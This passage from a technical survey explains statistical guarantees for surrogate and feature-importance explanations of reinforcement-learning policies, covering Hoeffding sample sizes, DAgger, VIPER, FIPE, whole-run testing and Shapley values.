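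The 459-state bound applies only if the surrogate matches the policy on every sampled state, and good surrogates often miss at least one. A surrogate with a true agreement of 99.9% has a 63% chance of matching on all 459 states, and one with 99.5% has only a 10% chance, although both meet the 99% requirement. The engineer can plan for this by deciding before sampling to allow some mismatches. By an exact binomial calculation, 662 states are enough if the plan allows one mismatch, and 1,001 if it allows three.

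Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, used Hoeffding's inequality to compare two controllers for a simulated chemical reactor. The original controller solved an optimisation problem at every step, which took 0.71 seconds on average. The neural network they trained to imitate it took 3 milliseconds. Here the network imitates a controller, whereas a surrogate imitates a network, but the statistics are the same. They ran 34,980 simulations from random initial states and counted a run as a success if the two controllers' actions never differed by more than a set amount. The success rate was 99.87%. After subtracting Hoeffding's margin of 0.87 percentage points, they state with 99% confidence that the true success rate is at least 99%.

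That is many more runs than the claim requires. With the binomial plan of 1,001 runs and at most three failures, a network this good would pass about 96% of the time. The procedure that led to 34,980 runs is also flawed, because it adds runs and repeats the test until the network passes or the number of runs reaches a maximum. Each repetition is another chance to pass by luck, which the formula for a single test doesn't cover. Planning ten tests and giving each a failure probability of $\delta/10$ would fix this, but would require about 43% more runs.

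### Testing on new states

Both formulas assume that the surrogate was fixed before anyone drew the test states. A tree with one leaf for each training state agrees perfectly with the policy on those states, so testing it on them doesn't show how well it agrees elsewhere.

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, recorded about 10,000 steps of each policy they studied. They generated textual explanations from this record, turned them into rules, and scored the rules on the same record. One of their refinement methods also shifts the rules' thresholds to improve the fit, which raised agreement on mountain car from 91.6% to 93.7%. Because the rules were scored on the data used to produce them, neither formula can turn these figures into a guarantee for new states. The rules are coarse, with fewer than 20 conditions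 on average, so the true agreement is probably not much lower. Scoring the rules on a fresh recording would settle this and would take little effort.

A random fifth of the recorded states is not an independent test set, because states 20 milliseconds apart are nearly identical and a random split will often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026), a paper on controlling fluid flow, avoids a similar problem by keeping all samples derived from one simulated state in the same set. The equivalent for a policy is to hold back whole episodes.

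Choosing the best of several surrogates also uses up the test states, since the winner probably owes some of its score to luck. The union bound puts a price on this. The probability that at least one of $k$ events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so if each surrogate's estimate fails with probability at most $\delta/k$, all $k$ estimates hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of states becomes

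$$n = \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the correction requires about 38,000 states for ten surrogates and 61,000 for a thousand. If an engineer skips the correction and tests 100 surrogates with just under 99% agreement, each on its own 459 states, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The engineer can also choose the best surrogate on one set of states and test it on a second set, which then needs only 26,500 states however many candidates there were.

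The same argument can cover every tree that a training algorithm could have produced, and then the engineer may build and test the tree on the same states. As *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) explains, PAC bounds of this kind express the sample size in terms of properties of the whole class of models. For trees, the class can be counted. A complete tree of depth $D$ has $2^D - 1$ questions and $2^D$ leaves. With $m$ possible questions and $K$ actions, there are at most

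$$N = m^{\,2^D-1}\, K^{\,2^D}$$

such trees. *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* (2026) notes that a shallower tree can be padded with dummy branches until it is complete, so the count includes shallower trees as well. Putting $N$ in place of $k$ gives the sample sizes below, for four inputs with 100 possible thresholds each and two actions.

| Trees covered by the guarantee | States needed at $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$ |
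|---|---|
| One tree, fixed in advance | 26,500 |
| All trees up to depth 3 | 264,000 |
| All trees up to depth 5 | 1.07 million |
| All trees up to depth 7 | 4.27 million |

The number of states required grows roughly in proportion to the number of leaves, so it roughly doubles with each level. Finer thresholds increase it less. A tree of depth 5 needs about 3.8 million states when its thresholds can take any value that a 32-bit number can represent. If thresholds can be any real number, the class contains infinitely many trees, and theorists replace the logarithm of its size with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. An engineer with a simulator has little reason to use a bound over the whole class, because a separate test set requires fewer states. Such a bound is useful when states are too scarce to set some aside for testing.

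### What a published score guarantees

Araballi, Khan and Mohan (2026), in *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules*, report that a surrogate with 16 fuzzy rules has a fidelity of 81.48% ± 0.43% to a policy for Lunar Lander with continuous thrust. A fuzzy rule has the form "if the lander is drifting left at high altitude, apply upward thrust with rightward correction". Each rule applies to a certain degree, and the surrogate's action is a weighted average over the rules.

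The ± is the standard deviation of the score over five repetitions with different random seeds, not a margin of error for the agreement. The number of test states limits the guarantee. Araballi and colleagues recorded 5,000 state-action pairs and set aside 20% for testing, so each score rests on 1,000 states. If those states are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 5.1 points at 99% confidence, twelve times the reported standard deviation, which puts the true agreement between 76.3% and 86.6%.

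The small spread is a little suspicious, because chance alone would make the scores vary by about 1.2 points if each repetition had counted matches on 1,000 fresh states. Either the repetitions shared many test states, or the score is not a simple count of matches. The paper doesn't specify how close two continuous thrusts must be to count as matching, so a reader can't tell which. The test states also come from the same recordings as the training states, and nothing indicates that all the states from a given landing were kept in the same set.

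The result still shows that the surrogate matches the policy in roughly four out of five of the states the policy visits, though the paper doesn't state what counts as a match. The paper's comparison with a decision tree is better supported. The tree has 16 leaves and scores 60.14%, and the 21-point gap is larger than both margins of error combined. A version with only four fuzzy rules scores 97.83%. Choosing it as the best of the four fuzzy versions widens the margin from 5.1 to 5.8 points under the union bound, which still leaves a lower bound of 92% if the test states were independent.

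### Conformal guarantees

None of these formulas depends on the shape of the state distribution. Conformal prediction shares this advantage, but it adjusts the explanation until it meets a chosen error rate rather than testing a finished explanation.

Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, apply conformal prediction to importance scores. For each image in a calibration set, they find the highest threshold at which the classifier still gives the same answer when it sees only the features scoring above the threshold. They then choose a single threshold that is no higher than the ones found for about a share $1-\varepsilon$ of these images, and use it for new images. If a new image is drawn independently from the same distribution, then with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ the features scoring above this threshold include a group that suffices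 for the classifier's answer.

This statement has no $\delta$, because the probability covers the calibration images and the new image together. The guarantee is therefore weaker, but it needs fewer samples. Standard conformal calibration at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ can work with as few as 99 cases, but about one calibration set in seven then gives a threshold that fails in more than 2% of new cases. Keeping the failure rate below 1% with 99% confidence takes 459 cases, by the same calculation as for a test that finds no disagreements.

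The method also has two gaps as a guarantee of sufficiency. The theorem doesn't rule out that keeping more features than the sufficient group can change the classifier's answer again. Alkhatib and Lowry also replace every removed feature with one fixed baseline value, so they don't check what happens when it takes other values.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that some failures cannot be detected by any certificate based on sampled predictions. They construct two models that differ only in the weight on an input that is always zero in the samples. The models make identical predictions in every test but diverge once that input is nonzero. This generalizes the earlier example of the stuck sensor in a redundant pair. Anyone who can choose the inputs can detect the difference before deployment by setting that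 input to 1 and comparing the outputs, so the paper overstates its result when it concludes that detection requires access to the model's internals.

None of this work covers explanations of a policy that acts over many steps. *CONFEX* (2025) gives conformal guarantees for counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for the output to change, but it doesn't cover sequential policies. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) covers sequential decisions, but it evaluates policies and doesn't explain them. The closest result for surrogates is *RGMDT* (2024), which extracts decision trees from reinforcement-learning policies and proves an upper limit on the value gap that depends on the tree's size. But a small value gap doesn't guarantee action agreement, as the example of the surrogate that always goes right shows.

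## What happens to the guarantee when the policy acts over many steps?

If a controller acts 50 times a second, a surrogate that picks the policy's action in 99% of states is still wrong once every two seconds on average. That may be good enough to explain a single action. But an operator predicting a whole manoeuvre, or an investigator retracing one, needs a surrogate that is right at every step, and high agreement in individual states is weak evidence of that.

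### From one step to a whole run

Suppose the explained policy $\pi$ controls the system for $T$ steps, and both $\pi$ and the surrogate $\hat\pi$ are deterministic. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that they disagree in the state reached at step $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the run. The union bound then limits the probability of at least one disagreement:

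$$\Pr[\text{disagreement somewhere in the run}] \le \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \varepsilon_t = T\varepsilon.$$

The surrogate therefore predicts every action in the run with probability at least $1 - T\varepsilon$, even if the steps aren't independent. Syed and Schapire use the same argument in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* to study a learner that imitates an expert.

Ten seconds at 50 Hz is 500 steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the lower bound on the probability is $1 - 500 \times 0.01 = -4$, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee that the surrogate predicts 95% of such runs from start to finish, $\varepsilon$ must be at most $0.05/500 = 0.0001$, or one disagreement in 10,000 steps. For an eight-hour shift, which has 1.44 million steps, the limit is about one in 29 million.

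The bound is this strict because it has to hold however the disagreements are spread over the runs. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 means an average of five disagreements per 500-step run. The surrogate could make exactly five mistakes in every run, or it could be wrong at every step in 1% of runs and predict the other 99% perfectly. If disagreements were independent, $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%, of runs would be free of mistakes. Successive states of a controller are similar, so disagreements probably come in bursts and the true share is probably higher, but the per-step figure alone isn't enough to work out how much higher.

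### Whose states?

The $\varepsilon$ in this bound is measured on states that the explained policy visits. That suits an explanation, because the surrogate's wrong predictions don't affect how the cart moves. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the surrogate makes an average of five wrong predictions in a ten-second run.

Things change if the surrogate takes over the controls. Until the first disagreement, it takes the same actions as the network, so the chance of a run without any disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. After the first disagreement, however, the surrogate may enter states that the network never reaches and that no one has tested. In the worst case it goes wrong at every remaining step. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, a run with a disagreement can lose at most $T$, and at most a share $T\varepsilon$ of runs contain one. The value gap is therefore at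 most

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le T \cdot T\varepsilon = T^2\varepsilon.$$

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss can grow with the square of the run's length, and Syed and Schapire derived a similar bound at about the same time. For a run of $T = 500$ steps with a per-step error rate of $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the bound allows a loss of 25 out of a possible 500. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it allows 2,500, which exceeds the maximum possible loss.

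The quadratic growth really occurs in some problems. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. Given the correct previous item, it errs with probability $\varepsilon$. When it has to work from its own previous output, the expected number of mistakes can reach

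$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

For $T = 500$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives about 225 mistakes, compared with five when the model always gets the correct previous item. The formula applies to a sequence whose items each have two possible values, where a mistake flips every later output until another mistake flips them back.

Syed and Schapire prove a weaker bound for stochastic explained policies, $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,T^2$, which is 200 times as large at $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the surrogate's action differs from the one the policy sampled. They also point out that such mismatches can be harmless. If an optimal policy chooses between two actions with equal probability in every state, both actions must be equally good, so a deterministic surrogate that always picks one of them will mismatch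 half the time but lose no reward.

An engineer sometimes also has to test an explanation on states outside the network's normal runs. For example, if an investigator wants to know what the network would do after a collision throws the machine into an unusual position, the test has to include states like that.

### Training on the surrogate's own states

Most methods for extracting a surrogate come from imitation learning, whose aim is a learner that can act by itself. The standard remedy for compounding mistakes is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues introduced. With a network as the expert, it works like this:

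1. Run the network and record each state together with the action the network took.
2. Fit a surrogate to the record.
3. Run the surrogate. For each state it visits, compute the action that the network would have taken, and add the pair to the record.
4. Fit a new surrogate to the whole record and go back to step 3.

After a fixed number of rounds, the engineer keeps the surrogate that does best in validation. Over those rounds, the record accumulates the situations that the surrogate's mistakes lead to, along with the actions the network would take to recover. Step 3 is laborious if the expert is a person, but a network needs only one evaluation per state. Ross and colleagues also describe a version in which the expert takes some of the actions during step 3, so that a poor early surrogate doesn't fill the record with irrelevant states, but they found that the plain version often works best.

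To see why training on these states helps, imagine a series of hybrid controllers. In hybrid $k$, the surrogate acts for the first $k$ steps and the network for the rest. Hybrid 0 is the network alone and hybrid $T$ is the surrogate alone. Hybrids $t$ and $t+1$ differ only in the action at step $t$, in a state that the surrogate has reached, and the network takes over after that. If one wrong action followed by the network's control never loses more than $u$, and the surrogate disagrees with the network in a share $\varepsilon$ of its own states, then adding up the $T$ differences gives

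$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le u\,T\varepsilon.$$

In the worst case, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the guarantee does not improve. But if the network can recover from a mistake within a few steps, $u$ stays small. With $u = 2$, $T = 500$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the surrogate loses at most 10 out of 500.

DAgger guarantees that, if the number of rounds $N$ grows roughly in proportion to $T$, at least one surrogate in the sequence has a loss of at most $\varepsilon_N + O(1/T)$ on the states it visits. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the loss of the best single surrogate on all the states collected in the $N$ rounds. This form of the theorem assumes unlimited runs in every round and a strongly convex loss. The guarantee is also relative to that best surrogate, so $\varepsilon_N$ is large whenever no surrogate of the permitted kind can imitate the network well.

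Two earlier algorithms by Ross and Bagnell have similar guarantees, but their outputs would make poor explanations. One trains a separate surrogate for every time step, so a ten-second run needs 500. The other produces a random mixture of surrogates. DAgger returns one deterministic surrogate, which a person may be able to read.

### Weighting states by what is at stake

In cart-pole, $u$ can be as large as the number of steps left, because one wrong push at a bad moment loses all of them. Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER to make the surrogate most accurate at such moments. They start from their lemma on the value gap, which follows from the same series of hybrids. The lemma sums the exact loss $V_t^\pi(s) - Q_t^\pi(s, \hat\pi(s))$ over the states that the surrogate visits, instead of replacing each loss with its maximum $u$.

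This exact loss is awkward to minimise directly, so they replace it with something larger but more convenient. Each state gets a weight

$$w_t(s) = V_t^\pi(s) - \min_a Q_t^\pi(s,a),$$

which is the loss from taking the worst available action once. The training loss is this weight times a convex function that is at least 1 whenever the two policies disagree. It is never smaller than the exact loss, so keeping it small also keeps the value gap small. To take invented figures, if the worst push costs 0.1 steps when the pole is upright and 300 steps when it is about to fall, one mistake in the second situation counts as much as 3,000 in the first.

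Running DAgger with this loss gives an algorithm that they call Q-DAgger. Their theorem covers Q-DAgger and guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that one of the $N$ surrogates satisfies

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le T\varepsilon_N + \tilde O(1), \qquad \text{provided that } N = \tilde\Theta\big(\ell_{\max}^2\, T^2 \log(1/\delta)\big).$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the average weighted loss of the best surrogate in hindsight, $\ell_{\max}$ is the maximum loss, and the tildes mean that logarithmic factors are omitted. The corresponding bound for plain DAgger is $uT\varepsilon_N$. It has an extra factor of $u$, but VIPER's $\varepsilon_N$ already includes the weights, so the two bounds aren't directly comparable. VIPER's bound is better if the surrogate is accurate in the few states with large weights.

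For a 500-step cart-pole run in which one mistake can lose all 500 steps, and with $\delta = 0.01$, the expression for the number of rounds comes to $500^2 \times 500^2 \times 4.6$, or about 290 billion, before any hidden constants. Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten runs each for Atari Pong. The theorem shows how the loss scales, but it doesn't certify a surrogate trained in practice.

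The guarantee doesn't apply to decision trees. Its proof needs a convex loss, which means roughly that a blend of two surrogates never has a higher loss than the average of their two losses. Linear rules can be blended by averaging their weights, but two trees that split on different conditions have no average, and a small change in a threshold can make the loss jump. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that no learning algorithm for trees has the guarantee the proof requires. VIPER, the version of Q-DAgger that produces trees, is therefore a heuristic.

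Each round of VIPER runs the latest tree for several episodes and adds the new states, with the network's actions, to the record. It then samples a training set from the record, with each state's probability proportional to its weight, and fits a tree with CART, a standard tree-fitting program. On average, this resampling has the same effect as weighting the loss inside CART. After the last round, VIPER selects the best tree by cross-validation. If the network outputs action probabilities and has no Q-function, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability instead. The weight then measures the gap between the log probabilities of the most and least likely actions. This gap can be large even in a state where the choice of action has little effect on the reward, so the weights may emphasise the wrong states.

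In 2018 the results were impressive, at least for return:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

On Pong, plain DAgger needed a tree of 7,967 nodes to reach a perfect score of 21. For a score of 20, it needed 3,459 nodes, while VIPER needed only 127. It is unclear whether such trees explain anything, since a person could follow one path through the half-cheetah tree's 4,878 questions but couldn't take in the whole tree. The comparisons also use return rather than how often the trees agree with the networks.

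### Later findings

The advantage over DAgger has not appeared in every test. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, which uses decision trees to turn networks into short Python programs. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues trained trees of equal size with the weighted and unweighted losses. On the original Atari Pong, the two performed about equally well on average. On simple control tasks, the weighting made little difference even to the weighted loss it is meant to reduce.

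They suggest three possible reasons. The weights may not help when the Q-values are poor estimates, as they can be when reconstructed from action probabilities. INTERPRETER's trees can also compare the difference between two inputs with a threshold, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's, while VIPER's trees test one input at a time. Finally, INTERPRETER limits the number of leaves, whereas the earlier comparison limited the depth. The second reason seems the most plausible for Pong. A tree that can test directly whether the ball is above the paddle needs few tests, so weighting can do little to reduce their number. The result suggests that the 2018 figures depend on the kind of tree, but it doesn't refute them.

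Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, criticise imitation itself. They instead compute the small tree with the highest possible return directly from a complete model of the task, and their solver can prove that no better tree of that size exists. Trees with seven questions came close to the best unrestricted policy in 8 of 13 tasks. VIPER's size-limited trees did significantly worse because they used questions on parts of the state space that the tree never reaches.

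That is a waste if the goal is a replacement controller, but the same questions may be useful if the goal is to explain the network, because an explanation needs to be right in states that only the network reaches. The optimal tree has no connection to any network, so it can't explain one.

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object that methods such as VIPER pursue return at the expense of consistency with the network. A VIPER tree pays little for disagreeing where little is at stake. Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the return:

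$$U_t(s) - \eta\,\big(\pi(a \mid s) - \hat\pi(a \mid s)\big)^2.$$

Here $U_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$ onwards, and a larger $\eta$ puts more emphasis on fidelity.

The supporting theory depends on two hypotheses. Under the first, the policy equivalence hypothesis, two policies count as equivalent if their runs match from the same initial state over a finite number of interactions. Liu and colleagues concede that matching outputs don't establish matching internal logic, and that a finite test has to replace an unlimited one. Unlike the bounds on sample size, the hypothesis gives no error rate for that substitution. The second, the stability hypothesis, is that neither the network nor the task changes. It fails if the network keeps learning after the extraction, though freezing the network's weights avoids this. Liu and colleagues also argue that the penalty doesn't reduce return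 when the sample is large enough, because the surrogate then converges to the network. That can only happen if the surrogate can represent the network, which they doubt elsewhere in the paper.

FIPE was tested on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The table shows the share of actions on which the surrogate and the network agreed, and the share of battles the surrogate won.

| Surrogate | Agreement, 3 units a side | Wins, 3 a side | Agreement, 8 units a side | Wins, 8 a side |
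|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE, decision tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

In the small battles, FIPE's tree is clearly the better explanation and also wins more often. In the large ones, the four surrogates agree with the network about equally often, but their win rates range from almost zero to nearly 80%. The support vector machine wins the most but is much harder to read than a tree. Even FIPE's best tree is far from predicting whole battles. It agrees with the network on 89.3% of steps, so the bound $1 - T\varepsilon$ drops below zero at the tenth step.

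DAgger, VIPER and FIPE all have to run the surrogate during training. That may be impossible if the engineer has only a log of the network's behaviour. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* introduces a method for this case, called EXPLAIN, which fits a linear surrogate to recorded runs. It uses the advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which is negative for actions worse than the policy's usual choice. The paper adapts an earlier theorem on policy improvement to limit the lost value:

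$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi},\, a \sim \hat\pi}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big] - \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\|\hat\pi - \pi\|_\infty^2.$$

The first term depends only on states that the network visited, so it can be calculated from the log. The second term uses the largest difference between the two policies in any state to account for states that the surrogate might drift into.

That allowance makes the bound very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of the norm is 495,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100 in total, so the bound is informative only when the norm is below about 0.014. If a deterministic surrogate disagrees with a deterministic network in even one state, however rare, the norm is at least 1 and the bound allows a loss of hundreds of thousands.

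EXPLAIN also doesn't minimise this bound. It replaces the norm with squared differences in action probabilities, averages them over the recorded states, and multiplies them by a user-chosen weight. This average can be small even if the policies differ completely in states that weren't recorded. The theorem therefore gives a reason to combine the two terms, but it doesn't certify the resulting surrogate.

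In the experiments, the combination helped where small mistakes compound. The experimenters trained a network to balance a pendulum using 100 possible actions, and recorded three, five or ten of its runs. Adding the advantage term raised the linear surrogate's average return and made it vary less across six repetitions. On mountain car, where small errors matter less, plain imitation was enough. In a simulated trading task, the surrogate's weights showed a simple rule, which was to buy when the total volume of buy orders at the best bid price exceeds that of sell orders at the best offer price, and to sell when it is smaller. This explanation is useful if it is right, but the similarity between the surrogate's profits and the original policy's is only indirect evidence that the original follows the same rule.

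### Testing whole runs

None of these training methods gives a finite guarantee for the final tree. A test after training can provide one, however the tree was produced. The most direct approach is to treat each run, rather than each state, as one sample in the test.

Hertneck and colleagues did this for the chemical reactor whose slow controller they replaced with a neural network. Let $\pi$ be the original controller and $\hat\pi$ the network that imitates it. For a run $X_i$, they define an indicator

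$$I(X_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \|\pi(x) - \hat\pi(x)\|_\infty \le \eta \text{ for every state } x \text{ in } X_i, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The indicator is zero if the error is excessive at any step of the run. States within a run depend on each other, but the runs start from independently drawn states, so their indicators are independent. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a lower bound on the share of successful runs, and its formula does not include the length of the run.

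Before the network was trained, the original controller was designed to be robust, meaning it keeps the reactor stable and within its limits even if every control input is off by up to the tolerance $\eta$. It does this by planning with limits slightly tighter than the real ones. A network error of up to $\eta$ then acts like a disturbance that the design already allows for. A run ends when the reactor reaches a small region around its target, where a simple linear controller is known to keep it stable, so a finite test supports a claim about all later times.

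For the reactor they set $\eta$ to 0.0051, on a coolant flow that ranges from 0 to 2. Since the network passed its test, they conclude with 99% confidence that it keeps the reactor stable and within its limits from at least 99% of starting states. The procedure, including the 1.6 million training samples, took about 500 hours on a four-core computer. The robust design was essential because an older design method would have permitted an error of at most $10^{-41}$, which no network could have learned to meet.

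Hertneck and colleagues prove this guarantee for controllers. Applying it to explanations is a short inference, because the statistical part needs only independent runs and a success criterion fixed in advance. For a surrogate of a deterministic policy, the criterion could be that it predicts every action in the run. Their runs came from the imitating network because it was going to control the reactor, whereas runs for testing an explanation should come from the policy being explained. The stability argument doesn't carry over, because a policy from reinforcement learning usually has no proven tolerance for errors. A surrogate that passes can predict the policy's runs, but this is no evidence that the runs are safe.

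If the surrogate makes no mistake in any test run, the count works as it does for single states, with runs in place of states. For 95% of runs at 95% confidence, $0.95^n$ has to be at most 0.05:

$$0.95^{58} \approx 0.051, \qquad 0.95^{59} \approx 0.048.$$

Fifty-nine error-free runs are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the surrogate predicts at least 95% of runs from beginning to end. At ten seconds each, they take less than ten minutes. Raising both figures to 99% requires 459 error-free runs, which take about an hour and a quarter.

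Deriving the guarantee from single steps takes far more testing. It requires $\varepsilon \le 0.0001$, which takes 29,956 independent states without a disagreement to establish with 95% confidence. Since states from the same run aren't independent, that could mean taking one state from each of 29,956 runs, or 83 hours of operation. The 59 runs contain almost as many states, 29,500, but all of them can be used because only the runs have to be independent. Testing whole runs also accounts for how the disagreements are actually spread, while the union bound is based on the worst case.

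Even a surrogate that predicts 99% of runs perfectly has only a 55% chance of passing all 59 runs. If the engineer decides in advance to use 93 runs and allow one failure, the guarantee stays the same and that surrogate's chance of passing rises to 76%.

The user may also not need a perfect run. The criterion could allow five wrong predictions in 500, or it could ignore disagreements that reduce return by less than a set amount, which would apply VIPER's weighting idea to the test. The second option requires trustworthy Q-values. If the explained policy is stochastic, the surrogate can't predict every random draw, so the criterion could instead limit the distance between the two policies' action probabilities at every step.

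Under any of the criteria, the certificate applies only to runs of the tested length that begin in states like the tested ones. A controller that operates all day has no natural episodes, and cutting one long log into ten-second pieces doesn't produce independent runs, because each piece starts where the last one stopped. In a simulator, the engineer can start every run from a random state. On a real machine, the 59 runs may have to come from separate occasions, and collecting them can take much longer than ten minutes.

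## What can be guaranteed for feature-importance explanations?

Feature-importance scores don't predict actions, so an engineer can't check them against the policy's actions the way they could check a surrogate. The engineer can instead use Shapley values as an exact target, which methods faster than exact computation can approximate to within a stated error. But even exact scores may not help anyone predict what the policy will do.

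### A Shapley value worked out by hand

Suppose the cart-pole controller pushes right if the pole is swinging to the right and otherwise pushes left. The controller has two inputs, the side the pole leans to and the direction it swings in, but ignores the lean. The shares of time below are invented.

| Lean | Swing | Share of time | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40% | Push right |
| Left | Left | 40% | Push left |
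| Right | Left | 10% | Push left |
| Left | Right | 10% | Push right |

The pole is now leaning right and swinging right, so the controller pushes right. Let $h(C)$ be the probability of a right push given only the features in the set $C$. With no features known, it is 0.5. Knowing only the lean raises it to 0.8, because the pole swings right four fifths of the time when it leans right. Knowing the swing raises it to 1, whether or not the lean is also known.

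The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average amount it adds to $h$, over all orders in which the $n$ features could become known:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[h(C \cup \{i\}) - h(C)\big].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features. Two features can be added in only two orders, and each feature's score is the average of what it adds in each. The swing adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its score is 0.35. The lean adds 0.3 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is 0.15. The scores sum to 0.5, the full rise from 0.5 to 1.

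The lean gets 30% of the credit even though the controller ignores it. The arithmetic is right, because knowing the lean helps someone guess the swing, and therefore the push. If all four combinations were equally common, the lean would score 0 and the swing 0.5.

Another option is to define $h$ by drawing the unknown inputs independently of the known ones. An input that doesn't affect the network's output then always scores zero, but computing the scores means running the network on combinations of readings that may never occur. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), KernelSHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, works this way by default. This definition is better for a monitor meant to detect pushes based on a faulty sensor, because the other one can give a nonzero score to a healthy sensor that the network never uses. Any guarantee about Shapley values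 has to specify which $h$ it refers to.

### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) adapted these scores to policies under the name SVERL. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) describes SVERL's three targets, each with its own $h$.

Behaviour is the probability of an action, as in the example. In state $s$, with only the readings $s_C$ known, it is

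$$h(C) = \sum_{s'} d^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s'),$$

where $d^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is how often the policy is in $s'$ when the known readings have these values.

Outcome is the return the controller actually receives. SVERL hides readings only in the state being explained. In that state, the controller draws its action from the behaviour probabilities, and it follows its usual policy everywhere else. Suppose a push to the right leads to 400 more steps and a push to the left leads to 300. The expected number is then 350 with nothing known, 380 with the lean known and 400 with the swing known, which gives the swing a score of 35 steps and the lean 15. These are the behaviour scores multiplied by the 100-step difference between the two pushes. The same relationship holds whenever there are two actions and the system never returns to exactly the same state. If the pole were nearly upright and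 the two pushes differed by only 0.1 steps, the outcome scores would be 0.035 and 0.015.

The prediction is an estimate of the return, for example from a value network. Suppose the estimate is 400 steps when the pole swings towards the side it leans to and 500 when it swings back, with an average of 420. Learning only which way the pole leans, or only which way it swings, leaves the estimate at 420. Learning both lowers it to 400 if the pole is swinging towards the side it leans to.

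| Target | Score of the swing | Score of the lean |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of pushing right) | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Outcome (steps) | 35 | 15 |
| Prediction (steps) | −10 | −10 |

According to *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), prediction scores do not show how features influence the agent's behaviour or its return. In the example, the two inputs matter equally to the prediction, but only one affects the push.

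All three targets depend on the state distribution. Behaviour and prediction average over the states that share the known readings, and outcome uses the behaviour probabilities. Engineers have to estimate this distribution from recorded states, and errors in the estimate lead to errors in the scores. Wrongly assuming that the four combinations are equally common changes the lean's score from 0.15 to 0, and computing the sum more precisely doesn't correct this error. Continuous readings make the estimate harder, because a log will rarely contain two states with exactly the same angle. Beechey and Şimşek call this a key challenge, and their experiments use only discrete states.

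### Sampling instead of summing

Every additional feature doubles the number of subsets, from 16 for four features to about 1.1 trillion for 40. Since each $h(C)$ is an average over states, computing one explanation exactly takes time of order $2^n \cdot |S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. If each $h(C)$ takes 1,000 evaluations of the policy, the 288 million evaluations that fit into eight hours are enough for 18 features in a single state.

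Sampling avoids the doubling. The engineer draws a random order of the features, records how much feature $i$ adds when its turn comes, and averages over $m$ orders. If the output is a probability, each addition lies between −1 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$m = \frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, this is about 106,000 orders, regardless of the number of features. An error of 0.1 with 95% confidence requires 738 orders. Each order needs at least two evaluations of the policy, so even this rough estimate requires far more than the 100 evaluations available in one control period.

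KernelSHAP uses each sampled subset to estimate all the scores at once. It chooses the scores that minimise

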